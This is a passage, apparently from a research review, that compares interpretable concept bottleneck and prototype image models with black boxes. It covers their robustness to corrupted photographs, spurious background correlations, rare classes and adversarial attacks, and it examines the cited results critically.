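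Monitoring the overall size of DCBM's concept activations, or their entropy (how evenly they are spread), does not catch this. The softmax makes the activations add up to 1 for every image. Even at the worst severity, the length of the activation vector, another measure of overall size, changed by less than 0.1%, and the entropy changed by less than 0.001.

For example, suppose three concepts have shares of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and noise changes them to 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34. The sum, length and entropy stay the same, but a different concept now has the largest share. With 2,048 nearly equal shares, noise can reorder the whole list in this way. LF-CBM and PCBM have no softmax, so a monitor that measures size might work better on them.

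Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the ranking instead, but leave the design of such a monitor to future work. In use, the monitor would have no clean version of the photograph to provide the correct ranking. The ranking also changes when little has gone wrong. On CIFAR-10, the mildest patch masking changed DCBM's top concept in 79% of photographs but lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 93%, so most alarms triggered by a change in the top concept would be false.

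A change of top concept may also matter less than it seems when the concept bank is large. Among thousands of concepts, several can mean nearly the same thing, and swapping one for another hardly changes the explanation. The study measured how stable the rankings were but didn't ask people whether the new explanations misled them.

Zhang and colleagues contrast a fairly stable encoding with a scrambled concept layer, but they measure the two differently, which is another reason for caution about where the damage happens. CLIP's encodings of images all lie in one region of the space, so even unrelated photographs share a component that raises their cosine similarity. Standardising removes that component.

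The hypothetical encodings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after the shared 10 is subtracted. Some of the apparent scrambling in the concept layer may therefore already be present in the encoding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't show how much of the lost accuracy each stage causes.

### Keeping only the stable concepts

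Corruption moves some concepts much more than others. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a shift score for each concept $k$:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\operatorname{mean}_x\big|r_k(x_{ij}) - r_k(x)\big|$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is the concept's score, before any softmax, for a clean training photograph $x$, and $x_{ij}$ is the same photograph with corruption $i$ at severity $j$. The shift score is the average change over all 50 combinations. For PCBM on CUB, they divided each shift by the concept's spread on clean photographs because the concept scores have no common scale. They then removed the concepts with the highest shifts and trained a new head on the rest, using only clean photographs. All of this happens once, before deployment, unlike methods that adapt a model to the photographs it receives in use.

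| Dataset | Model | Concepts kept | Gain on corrupted photographs | Remaining tail gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LF-CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | PCBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet | DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| CUB | LF-CBM | 206 of 329 | 3.2 | 16.2 |
| CUB | PCBM | 84 of 112 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| CUB | DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points, except for PCBM on CUB, where it fell by 1.6. Random concept subsets of the same sizes always did worse than the full bank on corrupted photographs, so the gain comes from which concepts remain rather than from having fewer.

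The pruned model needs a new head. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers kept the old one and set the removed concepts to their average values. They also checked that a head retrained on the full bank matched the original model's accuracy. One quicker way of fitting the head fell short by 4.4 to 10.6 points on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Using that weaker head as the baseline would have made pruning look much more effective than it is.

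The main results use the same ten corruptions to choose the concepts and to test them. To see whether the gains extend to unfamiliar corruptions, Zhang and colleagues left out one corruption at a time when ranking the concepts, then tested on it. The gains shrank only a little, to 0.4–1.2 points on ImageNet and 1.0–9.0 points on CUB. However, some of the corruptions resemble one another, so the one left out was not always very new.

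The CBMs were pruned, but the probe was not. A fair comparison would also remove the least stable directions from the encoding and retrain the probe on the rest. Until someone does this, the remaining gaps in the table may understate how far the pruned CBMs trail a black box.

For DCBM, the ranking also suggests a fault in how the bank is built. On ImageNet, its stable concepts tend to be large, sharp crops of whole objects, and its unstable ones are slivers. CLIP has to enlarge about half the crops in the bank because their shorter side is under 224 pixels. When the researchers shrank the crops behind stable concepts to 16 pixels and encoded them again, the median shift rose from 0.044 to 0.106.

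Low resolution is only part of the explanation, though. With a bank of 200 concepts, choosing by shift score beat a random choice by 4.7 points, and choosing the largest crops gained 2.5 of those points without using any corrupted photographs. Choosing large crops may also make the model's answers harder to interpret, since a reader learns less about why the model gave its answer from a match with a picture of a whole object than from a match with a beak or a wheel.

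### Designs that report better robustness

Three other papers report better robustness for particular kinds of CBM, but none compares its model with a black box on all the altered images it uses.

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, place concepts and photographs in a curved space that suits hierarchies such as animal, dog and terrier. Each concept has a cone around it, which is wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones. A photograph activates concept $i$ by

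$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the photograph's angle from the cone's axis, $\omega_i$ is the cone's half-width and $\eta$ sets how strict the test is. Suppose $\eta$ is 1.2 and a general concept has a half-width of 20 degrees. A photograph at 15 degrees activates it by 0.45. If noise pushes the photograph to 18 degrees, the activation falls to 0.30, but the concept stays active.

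On corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, this model was more accurate than LF-CBM in 13 of 15 settings. The overlap between its active concepts for clean and corrupted photographs, measured from 0 to 1, was also about 0.3 higher on average than LF-CBM's, and it stayed above 0.7 even at the worst severity.

Some of this advantage may come from how the models were compared. The hyperbolic model was already 2.7 to 4.3 points ahead of LF-CBM on clean photographs. Uyterlinde and colleagues also limited LF-CBM to as many active concepts as their own model used. On clean photographs, a similar limit of five concepts cut LF-CBM's accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0%, although limits of 20 or more made little difference.

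Wide cones might also produce a high overlap if the same general concepts are active in most photographs. Comparing unrelated photographs would show how much overlap to expect from this alone.

Uyterlinde and colleagues report results for their black box, a linear probe, only on clean photographs, so we can't calculate a tail gap. On those photographs, the probe beats the hyperbolic model by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.4 on CUB. They say their approach is poorly suited to fine-grained bird classification because CLIP-like encoders encode phrases such as "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather" almost identically. The largest tail gaps that Zhang and colleagues found were also on birds.

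In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) try to make concepts more robust by tying them to places in the photograph. Their model divides the photograph into regions, scores the concepts in each, and adds up the regions' contributions using learned weights. These weights could let the model rely less on regions that don't help identify the object.

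The spatial model made fewer errors than LF-CBM on 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, tied on fog, and made more on snow, brightness and pixelation. Its average error across all 15 was about 36%, compared with 39% for LF-CBM and 54% for PCBM.

This paper does test a black box, an ordinary ResNet-50, on corrupted photographs, but only for five corruptions. The spatial model lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 at the higher severities. The comparison leaves out every corruption on which the spatial model had done worse than LF-CBM, so the selection may favour it. The spatial model also uses three large pretrained models to find and describe its regions, while ResNet-50 uses none. Eisenberg and colleagues call these results supplementary evidence and don't claim that their model is more robust in general.

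DCBM does better when images change in style rather than quality. Prasse and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's objects in forms such as paintings, comics and embroidery. Its error rate rose by 22 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they made the crops, while another CBM's rose by 39. They used a larger CLIP encoder than Zhang and colleagues did and gave no black-box result for ImageNet-R. Still, DCBM was the least robust design on noise and missing pixels but lost less accuracy than the other CBM on ImageNet-R, so a CBM's robustness to one kind of change doesn't reliably predict its robustness to another.

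## How do they fare on rare groups and misleading correlations?

Results for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are mixed. CBMs trained on concepts labelled by people made far fewer mistakes than a standard network when the backgrounds of bird photographs changed. CBMs whose concepts came from general word lists, a language model or the training data relied on misleading backgrounds even more than a black box using the same encoder. On tabular data, an additive model can make a misleading pattern easy to spot, but it doesn't necessarily predict better for the people the pattern harms.

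### Birds on the wrong background

The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and co-workers built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds, such as woodpeckers. About 95% of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. In the test set, the background is unrelated to the kind of bird.

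A model that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the training photographs and wrong on the rest. Training minimises average error, so once a model has learned the background rule, only errors on the remaining 240 or so photographs can lead it to learn anything about birds, and a large network can memorise those photographs instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses this example to define a shortcut, a pattern that gives high training accuracy without solving the intended task. Models tend to take a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the real rule, as it is here because water is easier to recognise than the shape of a beak.

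Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which here is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. Waterbirds is a reasonable benchmark for measuring it because, in Bell and colleagues' review of benchmarks, it met all three conditions that ImageNetBG failed.

### The TravelingBirds test

The best result for CBMs is also one of the oldest. In 2020 Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and placing them on new backgrounds. In training, each of the 200 species had its own kind of background, so every black-billed cuckoo might appear on a forest path, for example. At test time they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoos might appear in a coffee shop.

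The table gives error rates in per cent. The first column comes from models trained and tested on the original photographs, and the second from models trained and tested on TravelingBirds.

| Model | Original photographs | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| CBM, halves trained jointly | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| CBM, one half after the other | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| CBM, halves trained separately | 24.0 | 48.2 |

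The CBMs were less accurate than the standard network on the original photographs but 13 to 14.5 points more accurate once the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues explain this by noting that species share concepts. A standard network can learn to associate each species with one background. But many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training. A CBM would have to learn all of those backgrounds to predict "black wing" from the scenery, and the wing itself is a simpler clue.

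The CBMs also trained on 112 attribute labels that the standard network trained without. On the original photographs, a black box that learned the same attributes as a side task had the lowest error, 16.2%. Koh and colleagues didn't report its error on TravelingBirds, so the CBMs' advantage there could come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. They also warn that an arbitrary set of concepts shouldn't be expected to make a model more robust.

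*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) repeated the test with newer designs. When the backgrounds were the same as in training, the most accurate existing designs were concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score. When the backgrounds changed, plain CBMs beat the paper's own more flexible design, MixCEM. The paper suggests that a single score lets through less information about the background. But plain CBMs lost this advantage when the test used an incomplete set of concepts.

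### The same encoder, with and without concepts

Most recent CBMs don't have hand-labelled attributes. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) compared three of them with a linear probe on the same CLIP encoder. One was a PCBM with a general bank of concepts, and another was an LF-CBM with concepts from GPT-3. The third learned its own concepts, as directions in the encoding that keep accuracy high.

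This version of Waterbirds is harder than the usual one because every training photograph has the expected background and every test photograph has the wrong one. Each kind of bird in the test set therefore forms a single group of exceptions, and the lower of the two groups' accuracies is the worst-group accuracy. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Expected backgrounds | Wrong backgrounds | Worse group | Gap on worse group |
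|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.4 | 54.1 | 44.7 | – |
| PCBM | 97.8 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 16.9 |
| LF-CBM | 98.8 | 46.2 | 35.3 | 9.4 |
| CBM with learned concepts | 98.8 | 45.0 | 38.7 | 6.0 |

All three CBMs scored slightly higher than the black box on expected backgrounds but clearly lower on wrong ones, where they did worse than guessing. A model that had merely failed to recognise the birds would score about 50%, the same as guessing, so these models must have been following the background. The probe did barely better than guessing. CLIP with no further training scored 61.1%, more than any of the trained models.

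The concept bank probably explains the PCBM's very low score. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) notes that in an earlier version of this comparison, none of the bank's concepts separated waterbirds from landbirds well. The bank did include words such as "beach", "forest" and "lake". A bottleneck like that loses much of the information about the bird but keeps information about the scenery.

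The same three CBMs beat the probe on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs. The training images showed cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test images showed both with shelves. The CBMs averaged 84% to 91%, against 80% for the probe, and led by 9 to 20 points on the worse class. The type of shift may explain the difference from Waterbirds, where the learned link between background and answer reverses (correlation shift). MetaShift is closer to diversity shift, because the shelves are new and aren't linked to the wrong animal. Two datasets are too few to establish that CBMs cope better with new backgrounds than with reversed ones.

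Prototype networks have the same weakness to some degree. On the standard version of Waterbirds, Enouen and Galhotra measured 92.3% average and 71.9% worst-group accuracy for PIP-Net, a prototype network, and 63.5% and 25.8% for their text-based CBM. The two models used different backbones, and training updated all of PIP-Net but left the CBM's encoder frozen, so the comparison is weak evidence about prototypes themselves. The CBM's strongest concepts included "harbor", "lake" and "forest". After users deleted such concepts and the researchers retrained the final layer in the ordinary way, the layer used "water" and "bamboo" instead.

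Enouen and Galhotra did not test a black box, but work by Bell and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They collected results for 22 ways of training a model to avoid shortcuts, using an opaque ResNet-50 for images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 78.4%, and the best method reached 87.0%. Bell and colleagues picked the final version of each model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires background labels. A team that already knows about the shortcut may therefore gain more by training a black box against it than by switching to an off-the-shelf CBM.

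### When bird concepts carry the background

Removing scenery from the concept bank helps but doesn't solve the problem. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, using a new final step. Where an ordinary CBM multiplies each concept score by a weight, theirs applies a separate curve to each score and adds up the results, as in an additive model. They get the curves by fitting boosted trees on the concept scores and splitting the trees' output into one part per concept.

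On Waterbirds, their model used ten concepts for each class. The researchers hand-sorted them into four about birds, such as "hooked seabird beak" and "duck-like body", and six they counted as background, such as "harbor", "lake" and "lacelike". They then retrained the final step using only the bird concepts and again using only the background ones, and did the same for a CBM with a linear final step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

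| Final step | Concepts | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 99.7 | 61.2 | 88.3 | 22.1 |
| Linear | Bird only | 99.6 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 35.2 |
| Linear | Background only | 99.6 | 50.1 | 86.9 | 14.6 |
| Curves | All | 99.6 | 58.0 | 89.3 | 34.9 |
| Curves | Bird only | 98.9 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 41.3 |
| Curves | Background only | 99.1 | 47.6 | 90.0 | 23.2 |

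On the expected backgrounds, the model with curves did about as well without any bird concepts as with all of them. Accuracy on a test set of ordinary photographs therefore could not have shown whether a model was recognising birds or lakes.

With bird concepts only, accuracy on the exceptions rose for both models. Yet the model with curves still got 82.7% of waterbirds right on water and only 41.3% on land. Because the dataset's makers pasted the backgrounds in, the birds in those two groups should be alike on average. Most of the 41-point difference must come from the background, which is leakage because every remaining concept describes a bird. CLIP probably gives "duck-like body" a higher score when there is water in the picture.

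*Discover-then-Name* (2024) found a milder version of the same problem. Its CBM extracts concepts from CLIP automatically and names them afterwards. The training photographs showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%, still 20 points below the accuracy for waterbirds on water.

Bénard and colleagues also set the contributions of the background concepts to zero without retraining. The linear model then scored 0% on both groups of exceptions and 100% on both ordinary groups. A perfect background detector would get the same scores, which is strange for a model that has lost its background concepts. They describe the model as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left, but a model with no signal would give every photograph the same answer, so it would be right about all the landbirds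 or all the waterbirds. Leakage could explain some dependence on the background, but complete dependence suggests a possible error in the results.

The change in the model with curves was easier to understand. Its accuracy rose to 97.7% for landbirds on water and fell to 36.1% for waterbirds on water, so it was now classifying most birds as landbirds. Because the model had not been retrained, the rest of it was still set to balance evidence it no longer received.

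The linear model failed more clearly on their version of MetaShift, which has five classes. Most beds in the training photographs had cats on them, while the beds in the test photographs had dogs. Zeroing the "cat" concept cut the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, but cut the accuracy of the model with curves only from 87% to 82%. Neither *Discover-then-Name* nor Bénard and colleagues tested a black box on these shifts, so their results show how CBMs fail but not whether a black box would do better.

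### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known misleading correlation in tabular data is the asthma pattern that Caruana and co-workers (2015) found. They fitted a GA2M to hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A hospital could use such a model to decide which patients were safe to treat at home.

Asthma looked protective in the records because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to choose whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that made them look low-risk.

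A team working on the same problem in the 1990s had found this pattern in a set of rules learned from the data. The team's neural network was more accurate than the rules, but they decided not to use it on patients. The network had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what other patterns like it the network had learned.

The case is good evidence that people can find a dangerous pattern by reading an additive model, but not that the model predicts better than a black box for asthmatics. Test records from the same hospitals reflect the same intensive care, so a model that includes the asthma pattern should score better on them than one without it. Measuring the harm would require records of asthmatics who did not get the extra care.

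### What a curve shows about a rare group

An additive model with no pairwise terms involving asthma has a single term for asthma, so a doctor has only one number to check. If that term is −0.3 on the log-odds scale, the model multiplies every asthmatic's predicted odds of dying by $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$, whatever their age or blood pressure. In a model made of hundreds of deep trees, the effect of asthma can differ from patient to patient, so no single number describes it.

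A plot also keeps rare groups visible. A group with 0.5% of the patients counts for only 0.5% of an accuracy score. On a curve for age, the range over 95 takes up as much of the axis as any other range of the same width, so a strange dip there is as easy to see as one at 60. This works only for groups defined by one or two columns.

But the parts of a curve that describe rare groups are also the least reliable. Suppose 20 patients in the training data are over 95 and 4 of them died. The observed risk $p$ is 20%, and the standard error of its log-odds is

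$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.56$$

A 95% confidence interval for the risk then runs from about 8% to 43%. With 2,000 patients and the same death rate, it would run from about 18% to 22%. Both sample sizes could produce the same step in the curve. A doctor who sees an odd value for a rare group therefore needs the number of patients to judge whether it more likely reflects a dangerous shortcut or two chance deaths. Smoothing the curve reduces the noise by pulling the rare group's risk towards that of its neighbours, which is wrong if the group really is different.

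Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that additive models that use only a few columns can also miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare subpopulations. The cause may be the same as for a small tree that gives a rare group no leaf of its own. A column that matters only to a few patients barely lowers the average error, so a penalty on extra columns can outweigh the gain. Once the column is dropped, the model has no curve in which a reader could notice the problem. Chang and colleagues considered tree-based models, the family that includes EBMs, the most trustworthy of the additive models they compared.

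### Rare classes

Sometimes the class a model must predict is itself rare. A collection of bird photographs might have thousands of pictures of sparrows and three of a seabird that seldom comes near land. Data with many rare classes are called long-tailed.

CBMs have a plausible advantage here, because they can learn what a hooked beak looks like from common species and reuse that for the rare one. Koh and colleagues worked out how much data this could save in a simple case, where the inputs determine both the concepts and the answer through linear formulas plus noise. As the training set grows, the extra error that comes from having limited data obeys

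$$\frac{\text{extra error of the CBM}}{\text{extra error of the standard model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and $r = 0.1$, the CBM has at most a tenth of the standard model's extra error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer ($r = 1$), the limit rises to about half.

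In practice, the reduction in training data varied. On knee x-rays, a CBM trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network. On birds, the jointly trained CBM was slightly ahead of the standard network when data were scarce, and the other two CBMs were behind throughout. These experiments shrank the whole training set, so they don't show what happens when one class is rare and others are common. The final step of a CBM must still learn from three photographs which concepts identify the seabird.

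These studies provide little evidence because none of them compared the accuracy of a CBM and a black box on rare classes after training both on the same long-tailed data. CUB has about 30 training photographs of each species, so even its hardest species isn't rare relative to the others.

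## Are they easier or harder to attack?

Interpretable-by-design models are not consistently easier or harder to attack than black boxes. Under attack, concept bottleneck models (CBMs) have kept more correct answers than black boxes in some tests and fewer in others, depending on what the attacker could change. An attacker can also change a CBM's concept scores without changing its answer, a weakness that black boxes lack. Prototype networks for text resisted attacks better than the same language models without prototypes, but nearly half of the improvement came from picking the settings that worked best against attacks.

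### Three things an attacker can change

An attack on a CBM can aim at any of three things:

- The final answer. The attacker alters a photograph so that the model mistakes one species for another. Black boxes have this weakness too.
- The concept scores. The attacker pushes a score such as "curved beak" up or down, so that the last step of the model works from false evidence.
- The explanation alone. The concept scores change but the answer doesn't, so a radiologist sees the right arthritis grade next to bone spurs that aren't there.

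A CBM computes its answer only from its concept scores, so nobody can change the answer without changing at least one score. But the scores can change without changing the answer. Koh and colleagues' x-ray model turns ten scores into one grade. If its last step were a plain sum, raising one score by 2 and lowering another by 2 would not change the grade, and ten scores would allow nine independent adjustments of this kind. The bird model's scores can also change without changing its answer, as long as the same species has the highest total.

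*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also distinguishes changes to the input from direct changes to the concept scores. Most of the studies below change the input.

How easy a model is to attack also depends on what the attacker knows. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the model's full architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. These terms describe the attacker's access, so a black-box attack on an interpretable model is possible. But a team that publishes an interpretable model so that people can check it also gives attackers white-box access.

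### Fragile concepts and sturdier answers

Two older studies seem to contradict each other. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked only the explanation. They trained CBMs on handwritten digits, the CUB birds and knee x-rays, then took 500 random test images from each dataset, skipping any that the model already misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly. They searched for barely visible pixel changes that would make the model stop detecting a concept but still give the same answer.

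The table gives the percentage of concepts the attacks removed. On the x-rays, where concepts have values instead of being present or absent, a concept counted as removed if its value changed by more than 2.

| How they trained the CBM | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves jointly | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| One half after the other | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| With altered images added, best version | 18 | 23 | 1 |

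A standard attack that ignored the concept scores removed at most 4% of concepts. Large changes like those in the table therefore required an attack that targeted the concepts, although strong blur or sensor noise can also reorder them.

A second attack made the model detect concepts that weren't in the picture. On bird images, it added about a third as many concepts as the jointly trained model had originally detected, and 92% of the original ones remained. A third attack removed and added concepts at once. Afterward, the number of concepts in both the old and new sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.20. Two sets of 30 concepts that share 10 would have the same overlap.

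Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, because concepts learned together with the answer are more likely to pick up accidental links to it. Their x-ray results only partly support this. Under an attack meant to change every concept at once, the concept values moved by an average of 1.06 in the sequentially trained model and 0.57 in the jointly trained one.

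The study does not compare concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with a black box, because a black box has no concept scores to attack. It shows that a CBM's explanation can be fragile, but not that a CBM is easier to fool than a black box.

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) compared concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with ordinary image networks under white-box attacks aimed at the final prediction. The CBMs kept higher accuracy, especially those whose two halves were trained one after the other.

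They also give a theoretical reason. They measure a model's vulnerability by how fast its output changes as the input changes, which is the size of the gradient $\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$. For a CBM that computes concepts $c = g(x)$ and then an answer $h(c)$, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x h(g(x)) = \nabla_x g(x)\,\nabla_c h(c)$$

Rasheed and colleagues argue that the product of a concept model's two gradients, from pixels to concepts and from concepts to the answer, should be smaller than a black box's gradient, because the concepts filter out variation that doesn't matter for the answer. The chain rule doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a small change to the pixels moves a concept score by 5, and each unit of that score moves a species' total by 3. The total then moves by 15, which makes the concept model more sensitive than a black box whose total moves by 10. They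 also point out that an ordinary network can be split into two stages in the same way. Their argument is a reasonable hypothesis about the effect of concept training, but it needs support from the experiments.

The two findings are compatible because a model's answer can stay the same even when the concepts behind it change. Sinha and colleagues required the answer to stay fixed and measured how far the concepts moved, while Rasheed and colleagues measured how often the answer stayed the same.

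### Changing the picture through a generator

In *Interpretable but Fragile* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (not the team that tested CBMs on corrupted photographs) tried to explain the conflict with a controlled comparison of a ResNet-50 and a post-hoc CBM built on the same backbone. They used CUB and RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 photographs in ten everyday classes with 18 labelled attributes.

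They altered pictures through an image generator instead of editing pixels directly. The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and they added a concept layer inside it. They could add noise to the latent code, which alters the whole picture gradually, or switch chosen concepts on or off before the generator produced the picture. Both classifiers then received the same altered picture.

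The table shows how often each model changed its answer on CUB, in per cent, for five of the nine settings they tried.

| Change to the picture | ResNet-50 | CBM | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest latent noise | 27.1 | 31.4 | 0.098 |
| Strongest latent noise | 92.6 | 93.2 | 0.098 |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.098 |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0 | 90.4 | 0.098 |

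The CBM changed its answer more often in all nine settings, and every p-value was below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. But if nine independent tests compare models that don't differ, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^9$, or about 37%. After correction, only the result for five switched concepts remained significant.

The CBM was probably a little more sensitive on these pictures, since it was more sensitive in all nine comparisons. It is much less certain that CBMs in general are more sensitive. Each p-value came from five random samples of 200 images, which could overlap, and the networks were not retrained between samples. The tests therefore can't show whether another pair of networks would differ in the same direction.

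RIVAL-10 was too easy to show a difference between the two models. The strongest latent noise changed only 0.02% of answers, and switching ten concepts changed about 6% for both models.

Zhang and colleagues made the task harder by adding ten classes that resemble the original ones. At a medium noise level, 6.1% of the CBM's answers changed, compared with 8.0% of the ResNet-50's. They suggest from results like this that bottlenecks are most useful when classes are similar, but their other experiments don't support this. On the same task with a DenseNet-161 backbone, 10.0% of the CBM's answers changed, compared with 6.7% of the black box's. The CBM also did slightly worse than the black box on CUB, whose 200 bird species are very similar.

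The number of concepts had no consistent effect either. When ten concepts were switched on RIVAL-10, a CBM with 27 concepts changed its answer slightly less often than the black box, and one with 36 did so slightly more often.

### What the selection and the switches leave out

The researchers kept only pictures on which both models gave the same answer, and treated that answer as correct. Both models therefore start at 100% accuracy, before any picture is changed. The excluded pictures are probably the ones nearest to a borderline for at least one of the models, where a small change is most likely to alter the answer. The shared answer can also be wrong, in which case a changed answer might be an improvement.

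Another problem is that switching concepts inside the generator, rather than in the CBM's own scores, changes what the picture shows. A bird redrawn with a different wing colour may look like another species, in which case a good model should change its answer. A model that predicts from named attributes might be expected to react more strongly to such a switch, so the CBM's higher rate of changed answers is weak evidence of a fault.

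### Searching for the worst change

Zhang and colleagues tested random changes and also an automated attack that searches for the most damaging change. They ran the attack on the CUB pictures at two strengths, first on the latent code and then on the generator's concepts. The table shows the percentage of answers that survived and the tail gap in points.

| Where the attack acted | Strength | ResNet-50 | CBM | Tail gap |
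|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 | −8.0 |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 | −15.5 |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 | 11.5 |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 3.0 |

The CBM was more robust when the attack targeted the latent code and less robust when it targeted the concepts. If the attack used 200 pictures, as the other tests did, the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 15.5-point gap is more than four standard errors from zero.

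Oddly, the CBM did worse than the black box under random latent noise but better under a deliberate latent attack. The bottleneck may block some of the most damaging changes, or the attack's search may have worked less well on the CBM and missed more damaging ones. Running several attacks on both models would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues present the attack as a stress test of the whole pipeline, including the generator, not as a head-to-head comparison.

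### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Failing to find a harmful change to an input doesn't prove that there is none. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no small change will alter the answer. It classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The guarantee holds if that answer is more common than any other by a wide margin.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

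$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length $R$ is called the certified radius. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.10, the winner gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 5%. Then $R = 0.05 \times (1.28 + 1.64) \approx 0.146$. If the vote is closer, at 60% to 30%, $R$ shrinks to about 0.039.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to the latent code. They used 1,000 noisy copies of each picture and cautious estimates of the two shares, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. On CUB with $\sigma = 0.10$, the vote matched the original answer for 81.7% of pictures with the ResNet-50 and 77.2% with the CBM, and the average radii were 0.103 and 0.092, respectively. The black box therefore had the stronger guarantees, even though the CBM withstood the latent attack better.

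On RIVAL-10, both models had an average radius of 0.246. At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.25, so the tie reflects the limits of the method as much as the models.

A similar calculation counts how many concepts can be switched with a guarantee that the vote's outcome won't change. On CUB, the average was below 0.01 for both models, so hardly any bird picture had a guarantee against even one switch.

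They also tested PixPNet, a prototype network, whose predictions changed more often than the ResNet-50's in all four settings they report. Under one level of latent noise, for example, they changed on 44.0% of pictures, compared with 39.2% for the ResNet-50. PixPNet's average certified radius was also smaller at every noise level.

These guarantees cover only the majority vote, not a single run of the model, and only changes the generator can produce. An attacker who edits pixels can make pictures the generator never would. Zhang and colleagues say their tests don't replace pixel-level ones, so they haven't directly checked either of the two older findings. Their results do show that the kind of change can affect which model looks more robust.

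### Measuring the distance to a wrong answer

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (May 2026), Sridhar trained a CBM on 15 of the CUB species, with 312 attributes and a linear last step, and calculated the smallest change in the concept scores that would change the answer. For a standard CBM, this change averaged 0.46. If only one score changed, it would have to move by just under half of its range from 0 to 1.

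He then added a training penalty for small distances. According to the abstract, this raised the distance from 0.46 to more than 4,200 and lowered accuracy by at most 2.2%, but these figures come from different versions of the model. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6% in the version with a distance of 4,249, while the version that lost only 2 points had a distance of 14.3.

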